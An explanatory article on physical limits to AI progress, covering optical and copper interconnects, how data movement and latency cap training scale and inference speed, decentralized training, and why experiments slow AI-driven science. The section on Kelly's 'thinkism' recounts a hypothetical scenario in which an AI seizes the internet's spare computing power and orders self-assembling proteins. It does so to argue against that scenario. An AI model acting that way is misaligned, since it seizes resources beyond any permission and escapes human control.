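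Short numbers also take up less bandwidth, which makes up for part of the difference. If the chips send data in the format they calculate in, the V100 does about 830 operations for each number it can send or receive, and Rubin about 4,900. By this measure, the ratio has risen sixfold in nine years. Shorter numbers probably explain part of the historical gap too, since Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with more than a tenfold gain in speed.

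NVLink also connects more GPUs at full speed than it used to. A Hopper system linked 8 and a Rubin rack links 72, which raises the total bandwidth from 7.2 to about 260 terabytes per second. But a large AI computer has to spread over many racks, and the connections between racks are slower. Each Rubin GPU's network connection to other racks carries 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second. NVLink's 3.6 terabytes per second counts both directions, so a GPU can send 1.8 terabytes per second to another GPU in its rack, nine times as much as it can send to another rack.

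### From laser to detector

In an optical link, a laser produces a steady beam, and a modulator varies its brightness to match the electrical signal. Kohli and Teissier report that NVIDIA and the chipmaker Broadcom use microring modulators, which are tiny loops of silicon beside a straight channel that carries the light.

*Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how silicon rings 12 to 24 micrometres across vary the brightness of light in a channel. Light builds up in a ring when a whole number of wavelengths fits around the loop, and the ring removes light of that wavelength from the channel. A small voltage changes how fast light travels in the silicon, which shifts the wavelength that fits. If the laser is tuned slightly off that wavelength, so that the ring removes only part of its light, a slight shift makes the light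 in the channel noticeably brighter or dimmer.

The light then enters a glass fibre. Good fibre loses less than 0.3 decibels per kilometre, so more than 99% of the light survives 100 metres. At the far end, a photodetector turns the light back into an electric current. An amplifier strengthens the current, and further circuits convert it into bits.

Copper loses much more power than fibre at these speeds. According to Kohli and Teissier, a 200-gigabit signal loses about 22 decibels between a processor and a socket at the edge of the circuit board, so only 0.6% of its power arrives. An optical signal carrying the same data would lose less power over 50 kilometres of fibre.

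Switching a microring takes less than 0.1 picojoules per bit, but Kohli and Teissier put a complete optical link with NVIDIA's or Broadcom's current technology at about 8. Most of the difference goes to the laser and the electronics. At 200 gigabits per second, the modulator and detector themselves distort the signal, so the link still needs error-correction circuits, which add delay and use energy.

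One way to reduce this overhead is to run more channels at lower speed. Kohli and Teissier favour small lasers called VCSELs, which shine upwards from the surface of a chip. The electrical signal varies their brightness directly, so they need no separate modulator. Kohli and Teissier estimate that a link with many VCSELs at 32 gigabits per second each could use about 0.75 picojoules per bit, including the electronics. They projected this from measurements of the parts, and nobody has yet demonstrated a complete link that uses so little energy.

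### The edge of the chip and the reach of copper

As a chip gets larger, its area grows faster than its edge, and most links have to leave through the edge. Rubin's 3.6 terabytes per second takes 144 channels at 200 gigabits per second each, 72 in each direction. Huang and colleagues note that memory chips occupy almost the whole edge of a processor's package, leaving gaps only millimetres wide for these channels and everything else.

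Engineers can get more data through a fixed length of chip edge by running each copper channel faster, but faster signals fade over shorter distances. At 200 gigabits per second, copper tracks on a circuit board work over tens of centimetres and unpowered cables over just under a metre. Amplifiers built into the cable can extend that to three metres, using another 1.1 picojoules per bit. They don't make the cable thinner, and space is already tight. A Blackwell rack contains more than 5,000 copper cables, totalling 3.2 kilometres.

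Copper's short reach limits the number of GPUs in a group more than it limits the bandwidth of each GPU. All 72 GPUs in a rack can have fast copper links because none is far from the central switches. A group of several thousand would need links of up to about 30 metres. Kohli and Teissier report that Huawei already connects 384 processors in one such group, and that Huawei and Google each plan groups of more than 9,000. The links within a group carry over 80% of a data centre's traffic during training. Sending a message through 30 metres of optical fibre adds a delay of only about 150 nanoseconds.

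Data centres have used optical links for longer distances for decades, usually with pluggable modules at the edge of a board. The electrical signal still has to cross the board to reach the module, and this takes about 3.5 picojoules per bit. Co-packaged optics removes most of that distance by converting the signal to light millimetres from the chip. It also eases the shortage of space for connections along the chip's edge, because one fibre can carry 8 to 16 colours of light, each with its own data. With eight colours at 200 gigabits per second each, nine fibres could carry all the data a Rubin GPU sends over NVLink. Some designs also send light out through the face of the chip, so bandwidth can grow with the chip's area.

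### What the links cost in power

The power that links need is their bandwidth multiplied by the energy used per bit. A Rubin GPU's links carry 3.6 terabytes, or 28.8 trillion bits, per second, so they use about 29 watts at 1 picojoule per bit, 144 watts at 5 and 432 watts at 15. These figures cover both ends of each link, and the switches at the far end use roughly half the power.

The estimates that Kohli and Teissier collected for current and expected technology fall within this range.

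| Type of link | Energy per bit (pJ) | Power for one Rubin GPU's traffic (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Copper cable, up to 1 m | 5 | 144 |
| Pluggable optics | 13.5 | 389 |
| Pluggable optics with simpler electronics | 10 | 288 |
| Co-packaged optics, NVIDIA and Broadcom | about 8 | 230 |
| Co-packaged VCSELs at about 100 Gbit/s (expected) | about 2 | 58 |

For a GPU that uses 1,500 watts, copper links would add about 10% to its power use and pluggable optics about 26%. The extra power is expensive for a company with thousands of racks, but it is far from a physical barrier.

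The table also shows why copper has lasted so long. Over distances that copper can cover, today's co-packaged optics would use more energy and add a complicated new component. Co-packaged optics have the advantage over longer distances, where the alternative is a pluggable module. They could become competitive with copper over shorter distances if links at 2 picojoules per bit reach the market. A prototype running at 108 gigabits per second per laser gives some support for expecting such links, since its optical part used 0.9 picojoules per bit.

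### Switches that redirect light

Switches also use energy. An ordinary network switch turns incoming light into an electrical signal, reads the address on each packet of data and turns the signal back into light. An optical circuit switch redirects the beam itself, for example with tiny movable mirrors. It needs no conversion, and the same switch can keep working when links get faster.

However, optical circuit switches can't read addresses, so software has to set each path in advance, and no data can pass while a path is changing. *ACOS* (Amir, Krebs and colleagues, 2026) gives switching times of just under 10 milliseconds for small switches with moving parts and under 100 microseconds for newer types. In 10 milliseconds, a Rubin GPU can send 18 gigabytes over NVLink.

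AI training can tolerate such pauses better than most work because its messages repeat the same pattern. Google's TPU v4 computers, built around the company's own AI chips, set their optical paths once at the start of a job. Amir and colleagues propose changing the paths several times within each round of training, using many small, cheap switches instead of large ones, whose cost grows with the square of the number of connections.

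In simulations, this design trained five of six language models about as fast as an ideal conventional network. The sixth was slower, though the difference shrank with faster links. Amir and colleagues estimate that the network would cost 27% less than a conventional one for about 4,000 GPUs, and 19% less for about 32,000. Nobody has built it at that size. Each switch also weakens the light, which limits how many switches the light can pass through. Optical switching looks like a way to make large networks cheaper, but it doesn't make it easier to get data off the chip.

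### What is on sale and what is planned

In late 2026, NVIDIA still uses copper to connect the GPUs inside its racks, including for every NVLink connection in the Rubin systems it began shipping in August. Co-packaged optics is arriving first in the slower network between racks, where NVIDIA offers it in its Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics switches.

NVIDIA claims that these switches make the network about five times more power-efficient and give "64x better signal integrity". The second claim is less impressive than it sounds, because it restates in other units the company's reported reduction in signal loss from about 22 decibels to about 4. A difference of 18 decibels is a factor of 63 in power. The fivefold saving is harder to check. Kohli and Teissier, who are promoting a rival technology, estimate that a complete link uses 13.5 picojoules with pluggable optics and 8 with co-packaged optics,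 which is only a 1.7-fold improvement. NVIDIA may be counting different parts of the network, so its fivefold figure may not apply to the whole link.

Optical NVLink is still at the planning stage. *Nvidia*, a report by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes NVIDIA's plans as of March 2026. The next version of the chip, Rubin Ultra, will mostly come in copper systems, including one that joins 288 GPUs in two neighbouring racks. A larger system will join 576 GPUs in eight racks, with copper inside each rack and co-packaged optics between racks. Patel and colleagues expect NVIDIA to make only a few of these larger systems, for testing.

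The generation after that, Feynman, should include a system of 1,152 GPUs with optical links between eight racks. NVIDIA's statements conflict on whether copper will remain inside the racks. Its technical blog describes optical links from rack to rack, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told financial analysts that the system would be "all CPO" (co-packaged optics). Patel and colleagues think copper will stay inside the racks, partly because optics there would be costly and hard to manufacture reliably. They also warn that Feynman is years away and its plans will probably change.

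Copper has less room to improve than it used to. Earlier generations gained bandwidth partly by doubling the speed of each channel, but Patel and colleagues report that NVIDIA has been unable to double it again for Feynman. If they are right, further growth in NVLink bandwidth must come from more channels or from optics next to the GPU.

### Heat, yield and repair

Temperature is a problem for any optical component close to a GPU. The wavelength a microring responds to shifts by about 0.08 nanometres per degree. Huang and colleagues list rings that respond to a band roughly 0.35 nanometres wide, so a change of four or five degrees moves a ring off its laser's wavelength. The industry specification for co-packaged parts covers 15 to 85 °C. Each ring therefore needs a small heater and a control circuit to hold it at the right wavelength while the processor beside it, which gives off hundreds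 of watts, warms and cools with its workload.

Manufacturing gets harder too. Yi and Wilkerson (2026) point out in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* that a package works only if all its parts work, so each added part makes failure more likely. If a package has ten parts and each is good 98% of the time, only 82% of packages will be good. Throwing away a bad package also costs more when it contains a GPU.

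The largest change for data centre operators may be in repairs. Optical modules are among the parts they replace most often. A technician can swap a pluggable module in place, but a fault in co-packaged optics could mean replacing a whole package or board. Yi and Wilkerson think these problems, and the lack of common standards, will decide how quickly the technology spreads. Their article is an opinion piece with no measurements of its own, and some early test results are more encouraging. Kohli and Teissier cite a trial in which Meta and Broadcom ran co-packaged links under stress for more than a million device-hours without any interruption of the light signal. Links with many slow channels can also include spares that take over when a channel fails.

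NVIDIA keeps the lasers in separate units outside the switch package, which avoids placing them beside the hottest chip but adds cost. VCSELs don't need a separate unit, but sending Rubin's 14.4 trillion bits per second at 32 gigabits per laser would take 450 of them per GPU, plus another 450 at the switches for the return traffic. A million GPUs would need 900 million, while makers of pluggable modules have shipped hundreds of millions over 25 years. This comparison overstates the difficulty because factories make these lasers in arrays, but production would still have to grow a good deal.

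As a compromise, Yi and Wilkerson suggest placing the optics near the package but not inside it. That keeps the copper path short while making the parts cooler and easier to replace. If even this took years to work well, builders could keep using pluggable modules for links too long for copper. For the 1,500-watt GPU, Kohli and Teissier's estimates imply that pluggable links would raise total power per GPU by about 9% compared with co-packaged ones, so a data centre with a fixed power supply could run about 8% fewer GPUs. If arithmetic speed keeps tripling every two years, the rate Gholami and colleagues found, faster chips would make up that loss in about two months. This estimate covers only power. Pluggable modules would also take up more space and need more electrical channels at the edge of the chip, which could hold back the largest groups of GPUs for a generation or two while smaller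 groups kept improving with copper.

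## How data movement limits training and running large AI models

Training a large AI model takes a very long series of small updates, and each can start only after the previous one finishes. Adding chips makes each update faster but leaves each chip with less work to do between messages. Beyond some number of chips, they spend most of their time waiting for data from each other.

A language model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, arranged in about a hundred layers. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of perhaps several million tokens forward through the layers and compares the model's predictions with the real text. It then works backward through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change, and these changes together are called the gradient. Each step starts from the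 parameters changed by the previous one, so the steps can't run in parallel. The longest chain of operations that must run one after another is called the run's serial depth.

### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of GPUs has a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups add up their gradients so that all the copies change in the same way. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter. For a model with 180 billion parameters and 16-bit numbers, that is about 720 gigabytes per copy per step.

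Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a few consecutive layers, like a station on an assembly line. Each station sends its output only to the next one, so there is little traffic, but the later stations sit idle until the first results reach them. Cutting the batch into *m* pieces shortens the wait. With *P* stations, each is idle for (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time, so eight stations are idle 47% of the time with 8 pieces and 18% with 32. A newer schedule fills the gaps with calculations that no other station is waiting for, and can remove the idle time entirely with about twice as many pieces as stations.

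Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer. Each GPU then has only part of a result, so the GPUs must combine their parts after every one or two matrix multiplications. No other method needs such frequent exchanges. Developers use tensor parallelism only over fast links such as NVLink, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, in which the research institute Epoch AI summarizes work it published by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

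Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses one or a few of them for each token. If the experts are on different GPUs, tokens must travel between GPUs in every layer.

Large training runs combine several ways of splitting the work across GPUs. The developers of the language model Falcon-180B split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, using 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. Splitting the batch alone 4,096 ways would have caused far more traffic. Amir and colleagues point out that the data exchanges for the different methods mostly happen at different times within a training step, so each can use the network's full bandwidth.

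### Where efficiency starts to fall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated every way of combining the four methods to find the largest run that a cluster could finish in three months. They assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computing under the Chinchilla scaling law. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters needs about 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP.

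Training a model ten times larger therefore takes 100 times as much arithmetic, and 100 times as many GPUs to finish in the same time. But if the batch size stays the same, each step contains only ten times as much arithmetic, so each GPU has a tenth as much to do per step. Its share of each matrix also shrinks. An H100, a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, needs matrices about 900 numbers wide to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. With smaller matrices, it has to wait for data from its memory. It also spends a larger share of each step waiting for the network.

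Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count a training run as efficient if its GPUs work at 80% or more of the speed a single GPU can sustain. For H100s training a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, efficiency falls below that level when the run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The limit for the older A100 is higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100 improved arithmetic speed more than it improved the links between GPUs.

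Adding GPUs beyond this point still helps, but less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to fall with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so a cluster with eight times as many GPUs would do four to five times as much work.

### The latency wall

Every training step has to pass through all the model's layers in order, once forward and once backward, no matter how many GPUs the cluster has. Each layer has two main matrix multiplications, so a step performs four per layer, each followed by an exchange between GPUs. If one multiplication and its exchange take at least t_latency, a step takes at least 4 · n_layer · t_latency.

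With *B* tokens per batch, a run on 20*N* tokens has 20*N*/*B* steps. To finish within t_train, it must satisfy

(20N/B) · 4 · n_layer · t_latency ≤ t_train

or, rearranged,

N ≤ t_train · B / (80 · n_layer · t_latency)

Epoch AI calculates this limit for a three-month training run with 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. Each step then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so about 1.8 billion steps fit in three months. Under these assumptions, the largest model that could be trained has about 365 trillion parameters, which Epoch rounds to 400 trillion. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Larger runs could not finish in three months with any number of chips.

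The 9-microsecond latency is partly measured and partly estimated. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that an A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds for a very small matrix multiplication with standard software, and they add about the same amount for the network. The compute limit depends on the square of the latency, so they trust their estimate of the limit only to within a factor of 10 to 100. In current training runs, a single matrix multiplication takes a millisecond or more, so these delays hardly matter.

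### When training would reach the limits

The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026, and finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the 40-fold increase from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take about 2.3 years.

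| Limit | Training compute (FLOP) | Date at fivefold yearly growth | Cost at 2024 rental prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency falls, original estimate | 2 × 10²⁸ | late 2027 | over $20 billion |
| Efficiency falls, with faster-growing batches | 3 × 10³⁰ | late 2030 | over $3 trillion |
| Latency wall, original estimate | 2 × 10³¹ | early 2032 | over $20 trillion |

Epoch estimates yearly growth at four- to sixfold, which would put the first date between summer 2027 and early 2028. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so the largest run may already be bigger than Grok 4's. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* speculates that Anthropic's Mythos may be among the first models large enough to make good use of 10²⁷ FLOP, but such a run would still be close to the trend.

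The costs are extrapolated from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate that 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars on rented H100s. Computing will get cheaper, but not necessarily fast enough to make a three-month run at the latency wall affordable by 2032, so cost could well stop the growth before latency does.

Falling efficiency would slow the growth of compute rather than stop it. Suppose developers kept adding GPUs fast enough for compute to grow fivefold a year at constant efficiency, but efficiency fell with the cube root of the number of GPUs from 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP onward. Compute would then grow 2.9-fold a year, and the next hundredfold increase would take 4.3 years instead of 2.9. If efficiency fell with the fourth root, it would take 3.8 years. The delay would be 11 to 17 months, probably less if larger models leave each GPU more work.

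### Larger batches

Doubling the batch size can halve the number of steps, which is the easiest way to reduce serial depth. It works because the gradient from one batch is an estimate, like an opinion poll, and more tokens make it more accurate. But once the estimate is good enough, more tokens add little. If *b* is the batch size and *b*_crit the critical batch size, the progress made in one step is roughly

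progress = maximum progress / (1 + b_crit/b)

At the critical batch size, each training step makes half the progress it would make with an infinitely large batch. *Power Lines* (2025) defines this size equivalently, as the one at which a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. Increasing the batch size further can therefore at most halve the number of steps.

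Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with about the cube root of model size, which in their model means it also grows with about the cube root of the number of training tokens. Later measurements suggest faster growth. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports growth with roughly the square root of the number of tokens as the standard finding, and its own measurements are consistent with this. *Power Lines* also found a power law in the number of tokens, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) found that the relation depends on the number of tokens and hardly at all on model size. With square-root growth, training on 100 times as many tokens takes only 10 times as many steps, compared with about 22 times under cube-root growth.

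Epoch AI put a similar growth rate into the model, with the batch size growing as the 0.47 power of the amount of text. This moved the point where efficiency falls from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a delay of about three years if compute grows fivefold a year. An even steeper relation, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, would move it to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic.

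DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens, about 16 times the 4 million in the latency-wall calculation. The compute limit grows with the square of the batch size, so batches that large would raise it about 250-fold if they worked equally well for the dense models in that calculation. Researchers have measured the relation mostly on small models, so the main uncertainty is whether it holds at much larger sizes.

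### Faster links and shallower models

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated H100 clusters with better hardware.

| H100 cluster | Largest efficient run, dense model (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary links | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink bandwidth between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink bandwidth and shorter delays | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and shorter delays | 9 × 10³¹ |

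Either improvement alone helps by a factor of 5 to 20, but both together help by a factor of 2,500. Optical links between racks could bring larger groups of GPUs closer to NVLink bandwidth. Shorter delays are harder to achieve, and Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. A tenfold reduction in latency, to 0.9 microseconds, would raise the latency wall a hundredfold. An exchange across the network would then take only a few times as long as a chip takes to read its own memory, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology could do better.

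Using fewer layers also shortens every step, and halving their number would quadruple the latency-limited compute. In the models used to derive the Chinchilla law, the number of layers grew as roughly the 0.27 power of the number of parameters. Those experiments weren't designed to find the best depth, so they don't show how much quality a wider, shallower model would lose. Developers could also train on fewer tokens per parameter, but that would use compute less efficiently.

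### Shorter training runs

A three-month cap on training time suits companies that release a few large models a year. In an intelligence explosion, developers might want to train each new generation in a week or a day, and both of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits are proportional to the square of the training time. With their original batch size, the latency wall for a one-week run is about 10²⁹ FLOP, and efficiency starts to fall at about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than Grok 4 used. For a one-day run, the wall is about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times Grok 4's compute.

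Larger batches greatly weaken this limit. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, describes a possible run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a size extrapolated from *Power Lines*. The run would need only about 1.8 million steps. At 4.3 milliseconds per step, unavoidable delays would total a little over two hours, or perhaps twice that with extra exchanges between the model's experts. Finishing in a few hours would still take hundreds of times as many chips as finishing in 100 days, so cost would prevent such a fast run long before latency did.

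If the critical batch size keeps growing as Epoch extrapolates, the number of chips limits how quickly one generation of AI can train the next much more than communication delays between chips do. If it stops growing, those delays could prevent large training runs from finishing within days.

### Training at several sites

Epoch's example divides the run among 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre. The sites would use 10 gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million GPUs. They would split each batch and combine their gradients once per step, after about 5 seconds of computing. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to go around the ring, which adds up to 12 hours over 1.8 million steps. Sending the gradients takes longer, about 190 milliseconds per step, even over links carrying 6 million gigabits per second.

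Epoch concludes that a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed for the buildings. This is strong evidence that distance alone would not delay training much, but weaker evidence against the loss of efficiency that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph predicted, because the estimate assumes that each site runs efficiently.

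Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and in May 2025 NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Both companies used data parallelism.

Synchronising less often makes much slower links usable. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) compared this with ordinary data parallelism on models of up to 4 billion parameters. When copies of a one-billion-parameter model synchronised every 30 steps, they did as well as ordinary training, with a prediction error of 2.48 or 2.49 either way. Synchronising every 100 steps gave slightly worse results in small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales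 Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo beat ordinary training on models of 4 and 10 billion parameters while sending less than a hundredth as much data.

However, model quality falls as more sites take part. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training at eight sites instead of one lowers quality as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites suggests a loss equivalent to a sixfold cut. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would make up the first loss in three months and the second in 13.

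These comparisons mostly measure how well a model predicts text, and *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) warns that researchers have hardly tested how such models perform on tasks after further training. The runs have also been small. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Its computers worked for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes synchronising. The model scored about as well as a conventional one trained with similar compute. By December 2025 a 72-billion-parameter run was under way, but the largest completed runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models. Epoch expects the difficulty of gathering enough chips to limit such projects more than bandwidth does.

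Synchronising less often saves bandwidth between sites but does little about the latency wall, because each site still takes its training steps in order and each step still goes through every layer. Only larger batches, fewer layers or faster data exchanges reduce the time this sequence takes.

### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

The latency-wall calculation assumes a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch's 2025 example has 72 trillion parameters but uses 4 trillion of them for each token (the active parameters), and it trains on 500 tokens per active parameter. Developers now use more text than the Chinchilla law recommends because the extra text lets a smaller model reach the same quality, and a smaller model is cheaper to run.

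For a given amount of compute, training on 500 tokens per active parameter instead of 20 uses five times as much text. If the batch size grows with the square root of the amount of text, the run takes about 2.2 times as many steps. Training a smaller model for longer therefore increases serial depth somewhat, but far less than the larger batches reduce it.

Mixture-of-experts models divide each batch among experts, which leaves fewer tokens for each matrix multiplication and makes GPUs more likely to wait for memory. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, sparsity (the ratio of all parameters to those used per token) helps only if the batch size can grow faster than the square root of sparsity. They assumed it would grow exactly as fast as the square root, but in their full simulation, mixture-of-experts models on H100s stayed efficient up to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, compared with 2 × 10²⁸ for dense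 models. The simulation sent each token to only one expert. Using several experts requires extra communication to combine their results, so the real advantage may be smaller.

Reinforcement learning has eased the communication limit more. A model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The copies of the model that write answers don't need to exchange data while they work. They can use parameters that are a few updates old, so they can keep writing while new ones arrive. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way over the internet with more than 800 computers. The computers writing answers used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

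Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a large cluster to go to writing such answers and other training text instead of learning from existing text. Splitting that work across sites is easy, but a model writes each answer one token at a time, and training can't use an answer before it is finished. At 460 tokens per second, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes 3.6 minutes, so 10,000 updates would take 25 days if each waited for answers from the latest model. If five updates could happen while each answer was being written, all 10,000 would take about five days.

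### How fast one model can think

The same chain of layers limits how quickly a finished model can write. Producing a token takes one forward pass, and the next pass can't start until the token is known. If a model has 120 layers, with two exchanges per layer and 9 microseconds for each exchange and its multiplication, a token takes at least

2 × 120 × 9 microseconds = 2.16 milliseconds

That allows about 460 tokens per second. Specialized hardware can be faster. In November 2024 the chipmaker Cerebras reported 969 tokens per second for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its wafer-sized processors. The model has 126 layers, so 9 microseconds per exchange would have limited it to about 440 tokens per second. The reported speed corresponds to about 4 microseconds per exchange.

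Software can also get around part of the limit. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, it generates text up to three times as fast. Cerebras's speed may come partly from this technique, in which case its hardware took longer than 4 microseconds per exchange.

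People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 3.3 tokens per second, so 460 tokens per second is about 140 times as fast as speech. Cutting the delay to 0.9 microseconds, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a likely minimum, would allow about 4,600 tokens per second, or 1,400 times the speed of speech. The thousandfold speed-up that Loosemore and Goertzel imagined is therefore close to the limit for a 120-layer model without such shortcuts. But speech is only a rough measure of thought. A model may write thousands of tokens to work out something a person sees at once, or it may state in one sentence something a person would need an hour to find.

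Adding chips to one copy of a model speeds up its arithmetic and memory reads, but not the exchanges between chips. Suppose each token takes 10 milliseconds of arithmetic and memory reads plus the 2.16 milliseconds of exchanges, so the model writes 82 tokens per second. With ten times as many chips, the arithmetic and memory reads take 1 millisecond and the speed rises to about 316 tokens per second. With 100 times as many, the speed reaches only about 440. The time spent on exchanges limits the overall speedup, which is an example of Amdahl's law.

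The same chips could instead run 100 separate copies. Each would still write 82 tokens per second, because it wouldn't have to wait for the others. Together they would write 8,200 tokens per second, almost 19 times as many as the single fast copy. But the fast copy would finish more than five times sooner on a problem where each step depends on the one before.

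## Why physical experiments do not speed up with computers

An AI system can get through a long chain of reasoning quickly, but to find out whether a drug shrinks a tumour, it has to wait for the drug to act. How long it waits depends on the experiment and on whether anyone can find a quicker way to learn the same thing.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked the idea of instant progress in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. Thinkism is his name for the belief that thought alone can solve problems. He quoted a scenario from the Singularity Institute, a group that promoted work on superhuman AI. In it, an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and learns to design proteins in a few more hours. It orders the proteins by email, and two days later they arrive and assemble themselves into a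 device that builds more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly answered that "not much" would really happen the day after such an AI appeared.

Most of his examples come from biology. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Collecting the data takes days, months or years, since faster computers don't speed up a cell's metabolism. An AI also could not study all past experiments on nuclear fission and have a working fusion reactor within a day. He wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would know nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. That is an overstatement, since smarter physicists might find something new in old data, but they could not check what happens at energies that no machine has reached.

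Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, perhaps a great deal. His examples count much more against the two-day scenario than against a singularity that takes twenty years. They don't support his claim that his readers need not worry about a singularity in their lifetimes. Even if an AI needed ten years of experiments to cure ageing, most of his readers would still live to see the cure.

### Anissimov's reply

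The futurist Michael Anissimov answered Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013) by arguing that a cleverer mind needs less data to reach the same conclusion. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels. The Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight was in 1783. He suggested that a superintelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser mind would need a thousand to learn.

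The Napoleon example is weaker than it looks. People recognised him because they had seen many better pictures of him, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how cells age. The balloon is a better example of an idea people could have had centuries earlier. But testing a balloon takes an afternoon, so experiments were never the obstacle to inventing it.

Anissimov also listed four ways to get more out of experiments: run them faster, use less material, run many at once and choose them better. He described a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds simultaneously, using 23 nanolitres of each. Shrinking an experiment can also shorten it. He proposed dropping a cell-sized diamond grain inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall of 56 metres takes 3.4 seconds, while a fall of a tenth of a millimetre takes 4.5 milliseconds, about 750 times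 less. Shrinking works here because a shorter fall takes less time, but a cell doesn't divide any sooner in a smaller dish. Running 1,536 dishes at once doesn't make the cells divide sooner either.

His historical example is the Second World War, which produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years. He estimates, subjectively by his own admission, that innovation ran at three to four times its pre-war rate, which is far less than a thousand times. Even that estimate is probably too high, because Britain already had a chain of radar stations in 1939 and the first jet aircraft flew a few days before the war began.

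A commenter in an online discussion of *Think Twice* pointed out that particle accelerators have no equivalent of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The commenter expected the slowest parts of a civilisation to hold back the rest.

### Where the time goes

Experimental projects involve several kinds of time, which have to be shortened in different ways. Kelly and Anissimov both discuss experiments as if they took only one kind.

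| Part of the duration | Does faster thought shorten it? | Does more money? | Do better tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physical process | Only by finding a different experiment | No | Sometimes |
| Preparing and running apparatus | A little, through better design | Yes | Yes |
| Queues | No, and it may lengthen them | Yes | Yes |
| Experiments that depend on earlier ones | Yes, if it saves whole rounds | Partly | Yes, if each round gets shorter |
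| Approval and other institutional steps | Only the reading and writing | A little | Only by providing better evidence |

Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so a full study of mouse lifespan takes at least that long at any budget. Loosemore and Goertzel discuss a silicon crystal that researchers must grow before they can study how to make chips from it. Such crystals grow by about a millimetre a minute, so a two-metre crystal takes more than 30 hours. Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that an AI might get the same information from clever experiments on a tiny scale. That seems plausible for studying how atoms join the crystal, which would need only a few micrometres of it, but checking whether a full-sized crystal comes out free of flaws requires growing one.

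Building the apparatus can take longer than running the experiment. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, switched it on in 2008 and announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. Much of the first 14 years went into developing, making and installing parts. More money, better factories or a better design could have shortened that work, but CERN would still have had to build the collider before it could produce any collisions.

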